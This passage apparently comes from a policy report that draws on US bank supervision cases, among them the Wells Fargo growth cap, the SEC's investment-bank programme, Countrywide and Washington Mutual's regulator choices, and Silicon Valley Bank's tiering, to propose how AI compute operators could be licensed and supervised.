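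The later delay had more to do with the terms of the order. The Federal Reserve wanted evidence that new controls worked across a company with about 260,000 employees, which was bound to take time. It also did not raise the growth limit for partial progress. Raising it in stages might have sped up the repairs, but would have given the company more chances to bargain.

The limit probably helped, because private letters had failed for years and the bank eventually satisfied its supervisors. By March 2026 it had no public consent orders for the first time in at least 15 years, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026). But the bank also had a new chief executive and several other orders to obey, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the growth limit. The main evidence that the bank is fixed also comes from the same supervisors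 who took so long to act.

### Narrower grounds for penalties

The OCC and the FDIC have since made it harder for themselves to use some of these powers. They proposed a rule in October 2025 and finalized it on August 27, 2026, effective November 2, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The rule contains the first binding definition of "unsafe or unsound practice". The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted similar standards through guidance, as Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026) explains.

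Some courts had relied on a description given to Congress in 1966, under which a practice was unsafe if it was imprudent and its "possible consequences" included abnormal risk or loss. The OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) replaces "possible" with "likely". Under the rule, an unsafe practice must be imprudent and, if it continues, likely to materially harm the bank's finances or create a material risk of loss to the insurance fund. Harm that has already happened also counts if it is material. The rule defines financial harm using every CAMELS component except management.

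The standard for issuing a matter requiring attention is lower. An examiner can issue one if an imprudent practice could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm under foreseeable conditions. An examiner can also issue one for an actual violation of banking law, although the agencies intend to act only on substantive violations, such as repeated ones or self-dealing by insiders.

Lesser weaknesses become "supervisory observations", which the bank may ignore. Examiners can't ask for a plan to fix them. Nor can they turn one into a matter requiring attention merely because the bank has ignored it for years, but they can still use the underlying facts when they grade the bank.

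The final rule mostly follows the proposal. The biggest change is that the new definition no longer covers individuals. One person lending recklessly could rarely do material harm to a very large bank, so under the proposal that person might have escaped punishment and moved to a smaller bank. The final rule also states that the threshold for material harm is lower at riskier, more complex banks.

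Supporters of the OCC/FDIC rule argue that examiners spend too much time on paperwork and make policy in private, one bank at a time. The American Action Forum says that examiners' nominally informal findings often work as mandates. Banks spend heavily on fixing them, with top consultants charging as much as $1,200 an hour. The OCC expects the rule to save its banks more than $100 million a year. The agency has also published its internal manual on these findings for the first time, according to Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026).

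Opponents reply, much like defenders of the management grade, that weak controls are an early warning and that an agency that waits until harm is likely may act too late. They also worry about unlikely but very damaging events. The agencies answer that the threshold for matters requiring attention is low enough for examiners to act early. They say examiners could have acted under that threshold at Silicon Valley Bank, since a sharp rise in interest rates was foreseeable in 2022. That is plausible, but the supervisors there were also slow to use the powers they already had.

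Wells Fargo is a harder case for the new rule. In 2009 the bank had a poor system for tracking complaints, and the wrongful fees later came to only $6.1 million. An examiner today would struggle to show that such a weakness threatened material harm to a bank of that size, and might be able to issue only an observation. The weak controls eventually cost the bank billions, but largely because regulators punished it.

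The fake accounts themselves broke the law, and breaking the law remains a separate ground for orders and fines. But the OCC does not issue matters requiring attention for violations of federal consumer financial law at banks with more than $10 billion in assets, because Congress gave that job to the CFPB.

A compute law would have to count harm to outsiders as well, because the theft of a customer's model might cost the operator very little.

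### A growth limit for a compute operator

A supervisor could cap an operator's computing power at its current level, measured in H100-equivalents, until the operator fixed its security or customer checks. The cap would have to cover the whole corporate group, as Wells Fargo's did, and any capacity the group rents from others. A cap in megawatts would be easier to meter, but newer chips do more work per watt, so the operator could still add computing power by replacing old chips.

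Such a freeze would hurt much sooner than the one on Wells Fargo. The fastest-growing of the bank's large rivals took more than seven years to grow to 2.4 times its size, while the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. If two operators started at the same size and one grew at that pace while the other was frozen, the frozen one would be a third of its competitor's size after a year. A freeze of a few months might therefore be enough, and the supervisor could release capacity in stages as the operator passed each test.

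A growth limit would also hurt the operator's customers. A limit on Amazon would restrict the computing capacity available to Anthropic, which might have done nothing wrong. The supervisor could exempt some customers and make the operator give up its profit on the extra capacity, as the Federal Reserve did with Wells Fargo's pandemic loans.

A growth limit also doesn't restrict the chips already running. If thieves could easily copy a model from an existing site, the supervisor would need an order covering that site, such as one requiring the operator to move the most valuable weights elsewhere until it had fixed the weakness.

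Closing a major cloud company would be at least as hard as closing a major bank. When a small bank fails, the FDIC can usually sell it over a weekend, and customers keep using their accounts. No bank could easily absorb Wells Fargo's 70 million customers that way. No cloud company has enough spare machines to take over Amazon's customers, many of whom have written their software around Amazon's own services. The government would have to keep the data centers running under new managers and would probably need many of the existing engineers.

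## Supervising the whole corporate group: the SEC's failed programme for investment banks

The Federal Reserve could limit the growth of the whole Wells Fargo group because it supervises the parent company. Overseeing an entire corporate group, and not only the unit that holds the licence, is called consolidated supervision.

A supervisor that looked only at the bank could miss trouble elsewhere in the group. The bank's owners can put their riskiest business in an affiliate (another company they control) that bank examiners may have no right to inspect. If the affiliate fails, frightened customers may leave the bank. A parent can also drain its bank by taking large dividends, or rescue it with new money, and the supervisor may not be able to tell from the bank's own records which to expect.

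### How bank law reaches the parent

Holding companies became common in the early twentieth century, when the law restricted bank branches. A parent company could instead own many separate banks, as well as factories or shops. Federal Reserve History's *Bank Holding Company Act of 1956* describes the fear that such groups would lend depositors' money to their own businesses, or press borrowers to buy from those businesses.

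The 1956 Act put these parent companies under the Federal Reserve. A company controls a bank if it has 25% of the voting shares, a majority of the directors, or a "controlling influence" over the bank's policies. Under a framework the Federal Reserve published in 2020, a smaller stake combined with other ties to the bank can meet the last test. Holding companies controlled 3,486 of the country's 4,026 banks at the end of 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Holding Companies* (2024).

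The Act also separates banking from ordinary commerce. A holding company can generally own no more than 5% of a nonfinancial business, though some groups may hold larger stakes as temporary investments.

Other rules limit dealings between a bank and its affiliates. A bank's loans to any one affiliate generally can't exceed 10% of the bank's capital, or 20% for all affiliates together, and the terms must be at least as good for the bank as those of a similar deal with an unrelated company. A bank with $1 billion of capital could therefore lend its parent's property company at most about $100 million, and would survive losing all of it.

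The parent must also be a "source of strength", able to put money into the bank when it is in distress. When Silvergate Bank wound itself up in 2023, the Federal Reserve ordered its parent to conserve cash, put depositors first and stop paying out capital. The evidence on whether this duty works is mixed. The Congressional Research Service cites one study finding that troubled banks with parents were more likely to get new capital and recovered faster. Another found that the duty had not meaningfully increased what the FDIC recovered from large failures in the financial crisis. Both studies cover the years before 2010, when Congress wrote the duty into law.

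### Five firms that didn't want the Federal Reserve

In the early 2000s, five big Wall Street investment banks had no comparable supervisor. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley did not own commercial banks, so the 1956 Act didn't apply to them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversaw only their broker-dealers, the units that buy and sell securities.

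Erik Sirri ran the SEC division responsible for the programme from 2006 to 2009. In the Yale Program on Financial Stability's *Lessons Learned Oral History Project Interview* (2021), he says the firms deliberately kept their riskiest positions outside the broker-dealer. The SEC had learned from the collapse of Drexel Burnham Lambert in 1990 that this did not protect the broker-dealer. Once people think the parent is failing, they stop trading with its subsidiary, even if the subsidiary is sound.

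The European Union prompted the change by requiring foreign financial groups to have a group-wide supervisor or face restrictions on their business there. Any of the five could have bought a small bank and come under Federal Reserve supervision, but Sirri says they did not want to. In January 2008, Federal Reserve staff asked four of them why, and the main reason they gave was how comprehensive that supervision was, according to Fortune's *Fed takes a flogging in FCIC report* (2011).

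In 2004 the SEC offered them an alternative, the Consolidated Supervised Entity program. A parent that joined agreed to let the SEC examine the group, to report the whole group's capital and to keep a pool of assets it could sell quickly. In return, its broker-dealer could use the firm's own risk models to calculate how much capital it needed. All five eventually joined, and any of them could leave.

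### What the SEC saw at Bear Stearns

The programme had about 25 staff to supervise five of the world's largest financial firms. Three "monitors" followed each firm, mostly through meetings and informal discussions, and seven other people did inspections. In March 2007 the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, decided to move the inspections to a new office, which had not finished any by mid-September 2008.

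These figures come from the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), an audit that Senator Grassley requested after Bear Stearns collapsed. The auditors also found that the SEC had admitted four of the five firms, including Bear Stearns, before completing their entry inspections.

The monitors had noticed a lot. Their problem was what happened next:

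| What SEC staff knew about Bear Stearns | What they did, according to the audit |
|---|---|
| Its mortgage holdings had grown for years and exceeded its own internal limits | Made no effort to limit them |
| Its assets were about 33 times its capital | Did not ask it to borrow less |
| Its mortgage risk team was short of staff and expertise, and sat close to the traders | Missed chances to press for changes |
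| Critics had questioned how its managers handled the failure of two of its hedge funds in June 2007 | Did not reassess its plan for communicating in a crisis |

Bear Stearns met the program's capital and liquidity requirements throughout. In early March 2008 it had $21 billion in assets it could sell quickly, more than four times the required $5 billion. Within about a week its lenders had withdrawn their funding, and on March 16 JPMorgan agreed to buy it with help from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

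The liquidity rule prepared firms to lose all their unsecured borrowing for a year, but it was based on the mistaken assumption that lenders would always lend against good collateral. In March 2008 they refused. Bear Stearns had seen this danger before its supervisor did, and began arranging firm commitments from secured lenders in November 2006. An examiner who took that as a warning about the rule could have raised the issue for all five firms.

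The auditors did not claim that weak supervision caused the collapse. The SEC's staff responded angrily to the audit, saying that the auditors had not interviewed the division's senior managers or anyone running Bear Stearns, and that their outside expert had spent only three hours with staff. The staff compared their own work to building a ten-foot levee where international standards required eight feet, and then facing a fifteen-foot surge.

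### Whether the voluntary design was to blame

Cox ended the program on September 26, 2008, the day after the audit came out. By then it had no firms left to supervise. Lehman was bankrupt, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a sale, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had moved to Federal Reserve supervision.

Cox explained the program's failure by saying that "voluntary regulation does not work". He argued that the program's mandate looked weak because firms could withdraw whenever they liked. This account also suited him, since it put much of the blame on Congress for never giving the SEC power over the parent companies.

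His predecessor disagreed about the program's record. In *Testimony of William H. Donaldson Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*, Donaldson (2010) pointed out that banks and insurers under compulsory rules had also failed. Citigroup needed a government rescue two months after the program closed, even though the Federal Reserve supervised it, so compulsion alone wasn't enough to prevent failures.

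Donaldson also rejected the common charge that the 2004 rules had lifted a cap on borrowing. Large broker-dealers had not faced such a cap since the 1970s, and no cap had ever applied to their parent companies. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Andrew Lo reviews 21 books on the financial crisis* (2011), the economist Andrew Lo agreed that the rules did not change the firms' leverage limits.

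A better criticism of the rules is that if a firm's own models showed that its broker-dealer needed less capital, the parent could use the surplus to expand other businesses without raising new money. The Baseline Scenario's *What Did the SEC Really Do in 2004?* (2012) makes this point but says the effect on borrowing was "perhaps not that much". Coffee (2009), a Columbia law professor, told the Senate that letting firms design their own models amounted to self-regulation.

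It is also unclear how much power the SEC had. In 2008 the staff told the auditors they had always believed they could make a parent company raise capital or shrink. In 2021 Sirri, who had led that staff, said the SEC could not have controlled the parent companies' borrowing. The auditors found no sign that anyone had pressed Bear Stearns to raise capital before March 2008, so nobody had tested that power.

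The threat to leave was probably weaker than Cox suggested, because a firm that left would have needed another group supervisor to satisfy the Europeans. Thin staffing and a poor liquidity rule seem to explain more of the failure. But the voluntary design may also have done harm by preventing other forms of supervision. Sirri's interview for the Yale Program on Financial Stability raises the possibility that, without the program, Congress might have acted or the firms might eventually have accepted the Federal Reserve as their supervisor.

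### Data centers inside bigger companies

Most of the large compute operators are parts of companies that do something else. In late 2026 the main groups look like this:

| Group | Other large businesses | AI developers it owns or has backed (not a full list) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Online retail, delivery | Its own model teams, Anthropic |
| Alphabet | Search, advertising, YouTube | Google DeepMind, Anthropic |
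| Microsoft | Office software, games | Its own model teams, OpenAI |
| Meta | Social networks | Meta Superintelligence Labs |
| Oracle | Databases, business software | None of the five frontier labs; rents to OpenAI |
| SpaceX | Rockets, satellite internet, the social network X | SpaceXAI |

If a government licensed only the unit that runs the data centers, a corporate group could put its buildings and chips in one subsidiary and sign up customers through another. Amazon already has separate companies, Amazon Data Services and Amazon Web Services, that could divide the work this way. The licensed subsidiary could then truthfully report its sister company as its only customer, and examiners would never see who was renting the chips.

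Examiners confined to the data centers could miss security problems too. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read US officials' email. Microsoft's leading theory was that the key had leaked from a protected system into its ordinary corporate network, though a federal review board said in 2024 that Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers got it. If that theory is right, an examiner who saw only the data centers could have found nothing wrong.

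The parent company also sets the budget. If SpaceX wanted more money for rockets, it could cut the security staff at Colossus. An examiner in Memphis would notice the cut but would have no right to question the executives who ordered it.

The parent company can be harder to identify than the table implies. In October 2025 Meta moved its Hyperion data center project in Louisiana into a joint venture. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80% and Meta owns 20%, and Meta leases the site. A test based only on shares would make Blue Owl the parent, although Meta will use the chips. A compute law would need something like the "controlling influence" test to cover whoever controls access to the machines.

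### Landlords that own part of the tenant

Investments in AI companies raise a similar difficulty. Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company after its reorganization in October 2025, though new investors have probably diluted that stake since. If those were voting shares in a bank, Microsoft would have been over the 25% threshold for control and might now be under it, even though its relationship with OpenAI has barely changed. Google's 14% stake in Anthropic in early 2025 came with no votes or board seats, but Anthropic's heavy dependence on Google's chips makes the investment less passive than those terms suggest.

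An operator that owns part of a customer has a reason to check it less strictly, because reporting a suspicious training run could reduce the value of the operator's stake. The bank rule on affiliates suggests requiring the operator to apply the same checks to its own AI lab, or to a company it has invested in, as it would to an unrelated customer. Examiners could compare the files to confirm this. If the stake exceeds some threshold, perhaps 5%, an outside firm could do the checks instead.

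Copying the separation of banking and commerce would go much further. Google would have to split its data centers from DeepMind, and Meta and SpaceX would face similar break-ups. The case for this is weaker than in banking, because the government insures the deposits that a bank's parent company might misuse, while compute operators get no comparable subsidy. Rivals could reasonably fear that Google will favor its own models, but competition law is a more natural way to deal with that.

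A rule requiring the parent company to support its licensed unit would matter most at neoclouds and is hardly needed at Amazon. CoreWeave, a neocloud, has borrowed heavily through subsidiaries that hold the chips bought with the loans. If a subsidiary defaulted, its lenders might take over machines holding a customer's model weights. The parent should have to pay for guarding or erasing the weights before that happens, and should set money aside for this because it may be short of cash when the subsidiary defaults.

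### The cost of following the risk

The payroll would be affordable. Fifty examiners for each of the five hyperscalers, compared with the SEC's five people per firm, would cost $100 million a year, assuming $400,000 a person including overheads. Finding 250 people who understand both AI chips and corporate security would be harder than paying them.

Intrusion is the more serious problem. Amazon employs about 1.5 million people, most of whom have nothing to do with AI, and examiners have no good reason to visit its warehouses. The Federal Reserve relies largely on other regulators to supervise a bank group's insurance and securities businesses. A compute supervisor could have even narrower access, limited to the parts of a group that can log in to the data centers, set their budgets, or sell or use their computing power. It would also need the right to question the parent's board about those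 subjects.

Companies would dispute this boundary, because they could describe almost any office as unrelated. The supervisor should therefore decide where it lies, subject to appeal, and every large operator should have to take part. Foreign parents, such as Amsterdam-based Nebius, would be harder to supervise. American law already requires some large foreign banks to put their US businesses under a US holding company, which gives the Federal Reserve a parent it can supervise. The same requirement would work for a foreign neocloud's American sites, but it would not cover people who can log in from abroad.

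## Choosing one's regulator: Countrywide and Washington Mutual

An American bank can change its supervisor by changing its charter. Under the "dual banking system", a bank may choose a state or a federal charter, and its charter determines which agencies examine it. To switch, the bank applies to the agency that grants the charter it wants. If that agency approves, the bank keeps its branches, loans and customers, and pays its examination fees to the new agency.

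Congress created this arrangement more or less by accident. When it set up national banks in 1863, many state banks refused to convert because the federal standards looked stricter. In 1865 Congress imposed a 10% tax on the paper money that state banks issued, and most of them converted. But state banks recovered as customers increasingly paid by check, which the tax didn't cover (Mullin 2019, *Shopping for Bank Regulators*).

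Banks mostly switch charters for ordinary reasons. Fifth Third Bank moved to a federal charter in 2019 to avoid dealing with several states. Small banks usually switch to state charters, since state officials are easier to reach. In the decade after the financial crisis, about 25 banks a year switched to state charters and about two to national ones.

Letting banks choose their regulator is dangerous because of how supervisors are funded. The OCC and most state supervisors depend on fees from the banks they supervise, but the FDIC's insurance fund bears the losses if those banks fail. An agency that drives away a large bank loses income, while the cost of supervising it too leniently falls mostly on others.

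### Countrywide leaves the OCC

Mortgage lenders can also choose the federal thrift charter, which is for savings institutions that put most of their money into home loans. Until 2011, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a Treasury bureau created in 1989, supervised these institutions and was funded by their fees.

Countrywide Financial, the biggest US mortgage lender, said in November 2006 that it wanted to become a thrift. Its stated reason was that OTS would supervise both its bank, then under the OCC, and the parent company, then under the Federal Reserve. The Los Angeles Times' *Countrywide seeks to become savings bank* (2006) added that national banks faced stricter capital guidelines. Countrywide's chief executive, Angelo Mozilo, said the change "aligns the regulatory supervision of the company with our strategic objectives", according to National Mortgage News. Countrywide became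 a thrift on March 12, 2007.

Countrywide also received more favorable accounting treatment under OTS. HousingWire reported that its old supervisors had required it to record a charge immediately when it eased the terms of certain loans. Mullin writes that OTS let it postpone foreclosures by modifying problem loans, which made the company look healthier than it was.

OTS deputy director Scott Polakoff said the agency had told Countrywide not to expect easier treatment, according to Campaign for America's Future (2008), a left-leaning advocacy group. But UPI (2008), summarizing a Washington Post investigation, described OTS as competing with other regulators to supervise the largest firms.

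OTS may have been a gentler supervisor than the OCC, but Countrywide's switch probably did little to cause its downfall. The company made many of its worst loans while the OCC supervised its bank, and Mozilo wrote in April 2006 that he had never seen a more toxic product than one of its mortgages. Countrywide nearly collapsed later in 2007, and Bank of America bought it in 2008. Neither the OCC nor OTS ever took public enforcement action against the bank, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' 2011 report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*.

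### Washington Mutual's 545 findings

Washington Mutual (WaMu), a Seattle thrift with about $300 billion in assets, was the largest institution OTS supervised. It paid 12 to 15% of the agency's fee income. The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010) makes clear that OTS did not neglect it. Examiners spent about 17,800 hours on the 2003 examination and more than 31,000 on each of the last two. They kept finding problems:

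| Examination year | Findings | Composite rating | Action over safety and soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 148 | 2 | None |
| 2004 | 116 | 2 | None |
| 2005 | 64 | 2 | None |
| 2006 | 45 | 2 | None |
| 2007 | 68 | 2 | None |
| 2008 | 104 | 3 in February, 4 on September 18 | Board resolution in March, private memorandum in September |

Some of the findings were serious. In 2003 WaMu's own reviewers reported an error rate of 29% on loans from outside brokers and lenders, against the bank's limit of 8%. By 2007 WaMu had 14 employees to oversee more than 34,000 brokers. At the end of that year, borrowers whose income it had not verified accounted for 73% of its "option ARMs", mortgages that let people pay so little each month that their debt could grow.

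Until February 2008, WaMu had a rating of 2, which meant it was considered fundamentally sound. OTS examiners told the inspectors general that they would have found it hard to justify a lower grade for WaMu's loans because the bank was making money and its borrowers were still paying. Under the agency's own handbook, however, profitable loans and low recent losses were not enough for a good grade if a lender was taking a lot of credit risk.

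OTS also followed up poorly on the problems it found. It relied largely on WaMu's own database to see which ones the bank had fixed, and in 2006 WaMu stopped marking which findings were repeats. The Senate investigators found that OTS kept its own records for all other thrifts.

After the downgrade to 3, OTS asked WaMu's board to pass a resolution promising improvements. WaMu's staff wrote the resolution, which dealt with raising money but not with the bank's lending. Two OTS regional managers objected, and their director approved it anyway. OTS then spent the summer negotiating a private memorandum of understanding and, at WaMu's request, dropped a requirement for an outside review of the board's oversight. It signed the memorandum on September 7 and closed the bank 18 days later.

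In October 2006 the federal agencies issued joint guidance telling lenders to check whether borrowers could afford their full payments. WaMu had a financial reason to delay, because it calculated that complying could cut its option ARM lending by a third. Its chief risk officer recommended waiting until the bank was "required to act". OTS, which told WaMu that it viewed the guidance as flexible, let the bank wait.

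### The dispute with the FDIC

The FDIC insured WaMu's deposits and had an examiner assigned to the bank. A 2002 interagency agreement required it to get OTS's permission and show that WaMu already posed a heightened risk before it could send more examiners. The inspectors general called this logic circular, because the FDIC needed access to find out how risky the bank was.

In 2006 OTS refused to let the FDIC take part in examinations of institutions rated 1 or 2. Levin (2010), in *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*, quotes OTS's regional director telling staff there would be "absolutely no FDIC participation." OTS partly relented after two months, but in 2007 it still wouldn't let the FDIC read WaMu's home-loan files. WaMu's generous rating therefore helped to keep out the FDIC examiners, who were the most likely to question it.

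By May 2008 the FDIC thought WaMu should be rated 4, mainly because results from a new model suggested that the bank needed another $5 billion of capital. OTS thought the model rested on faulty assumptions and kept its rating at 3. On September 8, OTS's chief operating officer was still insisting that the regional offices finish exchanging views first. Two days later the FDIC decided to tell WaMu's new chief executive its view directly. OTS lowered its rating to 4 on September 18.

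The FDIC could in theory have issued its own order, but it would normally have had to make a formal recommendation to OTS, allow 60 days for a response, and then win a vote of the FDIC's board, whose members included the director of OTS. FDIC officials decided that persuasion would be easier.

OTS closed WaMu on September 25 in the largest bank failure in US history. The FDIC sold it the same day to JPMorgan for about $1.9 billion, with no loss to the insurance fund. The FDIC's central estimate of the cost without a buyer was $41.5 billion, at a time when the fund held about $45 billion.

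### Whether the fees explain the leniency

The suspicion that OTS protected WaMu, its biggest payer, is understandable. John Reich, the agency's director, called WaMu's chief executive "my largest constituent" in a 2007 email. The Senate investigators thought OTS may have been lenient because it feared losing about $30 million a year if WaMu changed its charter. James Vanasek, a former chief risk officer at WaMu, wondered whether OTS could have survived WaMu's failure.

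These are inferences about motive, and the FDIC's behavior complicates them. The FDIC charged WaMu no insurance premiums from 2003 to 2006, so it had no income to protect, yet it considered the 2 rating appropriate until 2008. The bank's profits seem to have reassured both agencies. Their incentives did differ in the final months, but not only because of fees. William Isaac, a former FDIC chairman, pointed out that OTS wanted to rehabilitate WaMu, while the FDIC wanted to deal with it before it lost more value.

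Reich blamed the failure on a $16.4 billion run by depositors after Lehman Brothers collapsed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WaMu failed because of run on bank, former regulatory chief says*. The run was the immediate cause, but the inspectors general thought WaMu's bad loans would eventually have used up its capital. They conceded that nobody could know whether earlier orders would have saved the bank.

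### What Congress changed

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 abolished OTS effective July 2011 and divided its work among the remaining federal agencies. The OCC took over supervision of the federal thrifts.

The Act also restricted charter changes by banks in trouble, and the case of Colonial Bank in Alabama had shown why Congress should do so. In August 2007 the OCC found serious risks in Colonial's loans and management and began drafting a public order. Colonial moved to a state charter in June 2008, before the OCC had issued the order, and failed 14 months later. In July 2009 the federal agencies announced that they would not consider requests to convert while serious enforcement action was pending, and Congress put similar limits into law the next year.

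The law makes an exception if the new supervisor has a plan to deal with the problem and the old one doesn't object. This exception presumably allowed United Texas Bank to move to a national charter while under an order. Congress also kept the two features that had caused concern. Healthy banks may still choose their supervisor, and fees still fund the OCC.

### Two examiners, one bank

Individual bank failures can't establish that some supervisors are softer than others, because weak banks may seek out particular supervisors. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by studying the many state banks where state and federal examiners alternate. The law fixes the rotation, so neither the bank nor the agencies choose who comes next. If a bank's grade tends to drop when the federal team arrives and recover when the state team returns, the bank itself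 is unlikely to be the reason.

The study covered state banks with less than $10 billion in assets and a rating of 3 or better, from 1996 to 2010, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading banks more often. Banks also reported worse assets, lower returns and higher capital ratios under federal examiners.

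States whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones also had more bank failures, and their banks were less likely to repay government aid. This is weaker evidence than the gap in ratings, because states differ in many ways, while the rotation allows a fair comparison within the same bank.

Agarwal and colleagues traced the gap to how much weight examiners gave the local economy and, to some extent, to differences in resources. They found no evidence that self-interest explained it, such as examiners hoping for jobs at the banks. Examiners can apparently be too lenient without being corrupt, because they care about local borrowers and employers.

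The banks in this study did not choose their examiners, but a bank can do so by changing its charter. Marcelo Rezende of the Federal Reserve Board compared banks that switched charters with others that had started with the same rating. The switchers went on to receive better ratings but failed more often. If they had earned the better ratings by becoming safer, they should have failed less often.

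### The case for rival supervisors

Defenders of the dual system argue that a supervisor with no rival can charge too much, refuse anything unfamiliar and take as long as it likes. Competition gives agencies a reason to cut fees and pointless paperwork. It also allows experiments, such as Wyoming's charter for digital-asset banks, which Custodia holds.

Multiple supervisors also provide more than one opinion. Arthur Wilmarth, a law professor at George Washington University, notes that some state officials warned in the 2000s that something was wrong. A single national supervisor doesn't guarantee better results. Canada and Britain both had consolidated systems, but Canada came through the crisis fairly well and Britain did badly.

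In 2002, the economist John Weinberg offered a way to reconcile the two sides. In his model, competition between agencies becomes a race to the bottom when their budgets cover the cost of examinations but not the cost of failures. If each agency also had to pay for the failures, competition could work well. That would be hard to arrange for banks, and harder for compute operators, because nobody can reliably estimate the cost of a stolen or dangerous model.

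### Where the next data center goes

Countrywide changed supervisors without relocating. A compute operator could do the same if its licence depended on where the company was registered. If the licence instead depended on where the chips are, an operator that disliked its examiners would have to move the machines or sell the site. Very few would do so, because they would lose months of use from chips that quickly become outdated and would need to find a new power supply.

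New sites are a different matter, and at the pace of 2025 they would soon outnumber existing ones. A state with 10% of the world's AI chips that attracted no new ones would have about 3% after a year in which the world's stock tripled. Its officials would notice that decline long before any existing data center left.

Examination costs would hardly influence where companies build, because fifty examiners would cost an operator about $20 million a year, while a large AI data center costs billions. Power, land and speed matter far more. But an operator would care about a supervisor that could delay an opening or make it turn away customers, much as WaMu cared about losing a third of a profitable business.

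The pull is probably real among US states. Dozens of them already offer tax breaks to attract data centers, and some local governments depend heavily on the taxes these sites pay. State compute examiners would feel the same concern for the local economy that seems to have made state bank examiners more lenient. They would also supervise sites whose customers and possible victims mostly live elsewhere.

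Companies also move between countries when a government restricts them. Singapore largely stopped approving new data centers from 2019 to early 2022 to save power and land, and many developers built across the border in Johor, Malaysia. Supervision would likely have a smaller effect, because Singapore was turning companies away rather than asking them to accept examiners. American export rules also limit where the best chips can go. Still, an AI developer can train a model from almost any distance, so a lightly supervised site abroad could serve the same customers.

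Strict supervision can also attract business. In the 1860s national banks' notes traded close to face value, while state banks' notes often traded at a discount. A developer worried about theft might likewise pay more to keep its models in a data center that strict examiners had inspected, though a customer trying to avoid questions would prefer one with lenient examiners.

### A federal licence or mutual recognition

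A single federal licence would stop operators from pressing American states to compete by loosening their rules. Congress could still let states add stricter rules, as it generally does for consumer protection at banks. If fees were proportional to computing power, though, Google would pay about a third of the five hyperscalers' total, more than twice Washington Mutual's share of the Office of Thrift Supervision's income. The agency would be more independent with money from Congress or a levy that did not depend on any one company.

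The main supervisor would also need someone to challenge it. Another agency, perhaps one responsible for national security, could have the right to enter any licensed site and read any file without the supervisor's permission, and should be able to issue an emergency order without its vote. The FDIC had neither power in usable form at Washington Mutual.

A federal licence would not apply to sites abroad. Under mutual recognition, governments would accept each other's examinations, so Microsoft would not have to answer the same questions in dozens of countries. But operators could again choose their regulator, by getting a licence from the most lenient member and using it everywhere. European banking has had this problem. Landsbanki, an Icelandic bank, collected deposits in Britain and the Netherlands mainly under Icelandic supervision, and when it failed in 2008 the British and Dutch governments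 had to repay most of the savers.

Member countries could copy the rotation used for American state banks. Examiners from two governments would take turns inspecting the same data center, using the same standards and seeing each other's reports. If one country's examiners regularly gave higher grades, the other countries would find out and could stop accepting those grades. There are only a few hyperscalers, but they have enough sites for a pattern to show within a few years.

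Countries could also license companies according to whom they serve. Singapore's new law does this for cloud companies with enough revenue from users there, so a company could not escape the licence just by moving its servers to Johor. This approach would give countries with large markets strong leverage over the hyperscalers. It would have much less effect on a small operator that is based in a country outside the agreement and rents chips to customers who are also outside it.

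## Silicon Valley Bank: lighter rules for smaller firms and a failure under supervision

American law applies stricter rules and closer supervision to larger or riskier firms, an approach called tiering. Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, grew into a stricter tier in 2021. Its supervisors were still adjusting to the change when it failed in March 2023.

### How the rules rise with size

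Tiering makes sense because the failure of a large bank does more damage, while a small bank has fewer loans over which to spread the cost of compliance. The Federal Reserve sorts the banking groups it supervises mainly by assets:

| Group | Assets |
|---|---|
| Community | Less than $10 billion |
| Regional | $10 billion to $100 billion |
| Large and foreign | $100 billion or more, and foreign banks |
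| Global systemically important | Eight US groups whose failure could endanger the whole system |

Written rules also get stricter with size. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required "enhanced prudential standards" for groups with at least $50 billion in assets. These include stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in a bad economy, and tougher requirements for capital and liquidity.

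In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide how to treat groups between $100 billion and $250 billion. In 2019 the Federal Reserve chose a lighter version of the standards for most of them. It had already raised the size at which a bank moves to the large-bank supervisors from $50 billion to $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had just passed $50 billion. The *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's 2023 review of the failure found that this change alone delayed closer supervision by at least three years.

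The bank ended 2020 with $113 billion in assets, but the $100 billion threshold applied to its average over four quarters, so it did not cross until mid-2021. Some requirements then had long transition periods:

| Requirement | Under the rules before 2019 | At Silicon Valley Bank when it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Stress test run by the Federal Reserve | Earlier | First one due in 2024 |
| Liquidity coverage ratio (enough cash-like assets for 30 days of heavy withdrawals) | Full version | Not yet in force |
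| Net stable funding ratio (enough long-lasting funding) | Full version | Not yet in force |
| Losses on bonds available for sale | Reduced regulatory capital | Did not count |

The Federal Reserve calculated that under the old rules, the bank's liquid assets would have been about 9% short of the requirement in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023, and the bank would have had to address the shortfall. Its regulatory capital would also have been $1.9 billion lower. However, most of its losses were on bonds it said it would hold to maturity, and neither version of the rules counted those losses. The bank might also have avoided the full liquidity rule by keeping its foreign business under a $10 billion limit.

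The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* concedes that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure. No liquidity rule prepares a bank for customers trying to withdraw most of its deposits in two days.

### Fourfold growth and a two-day run

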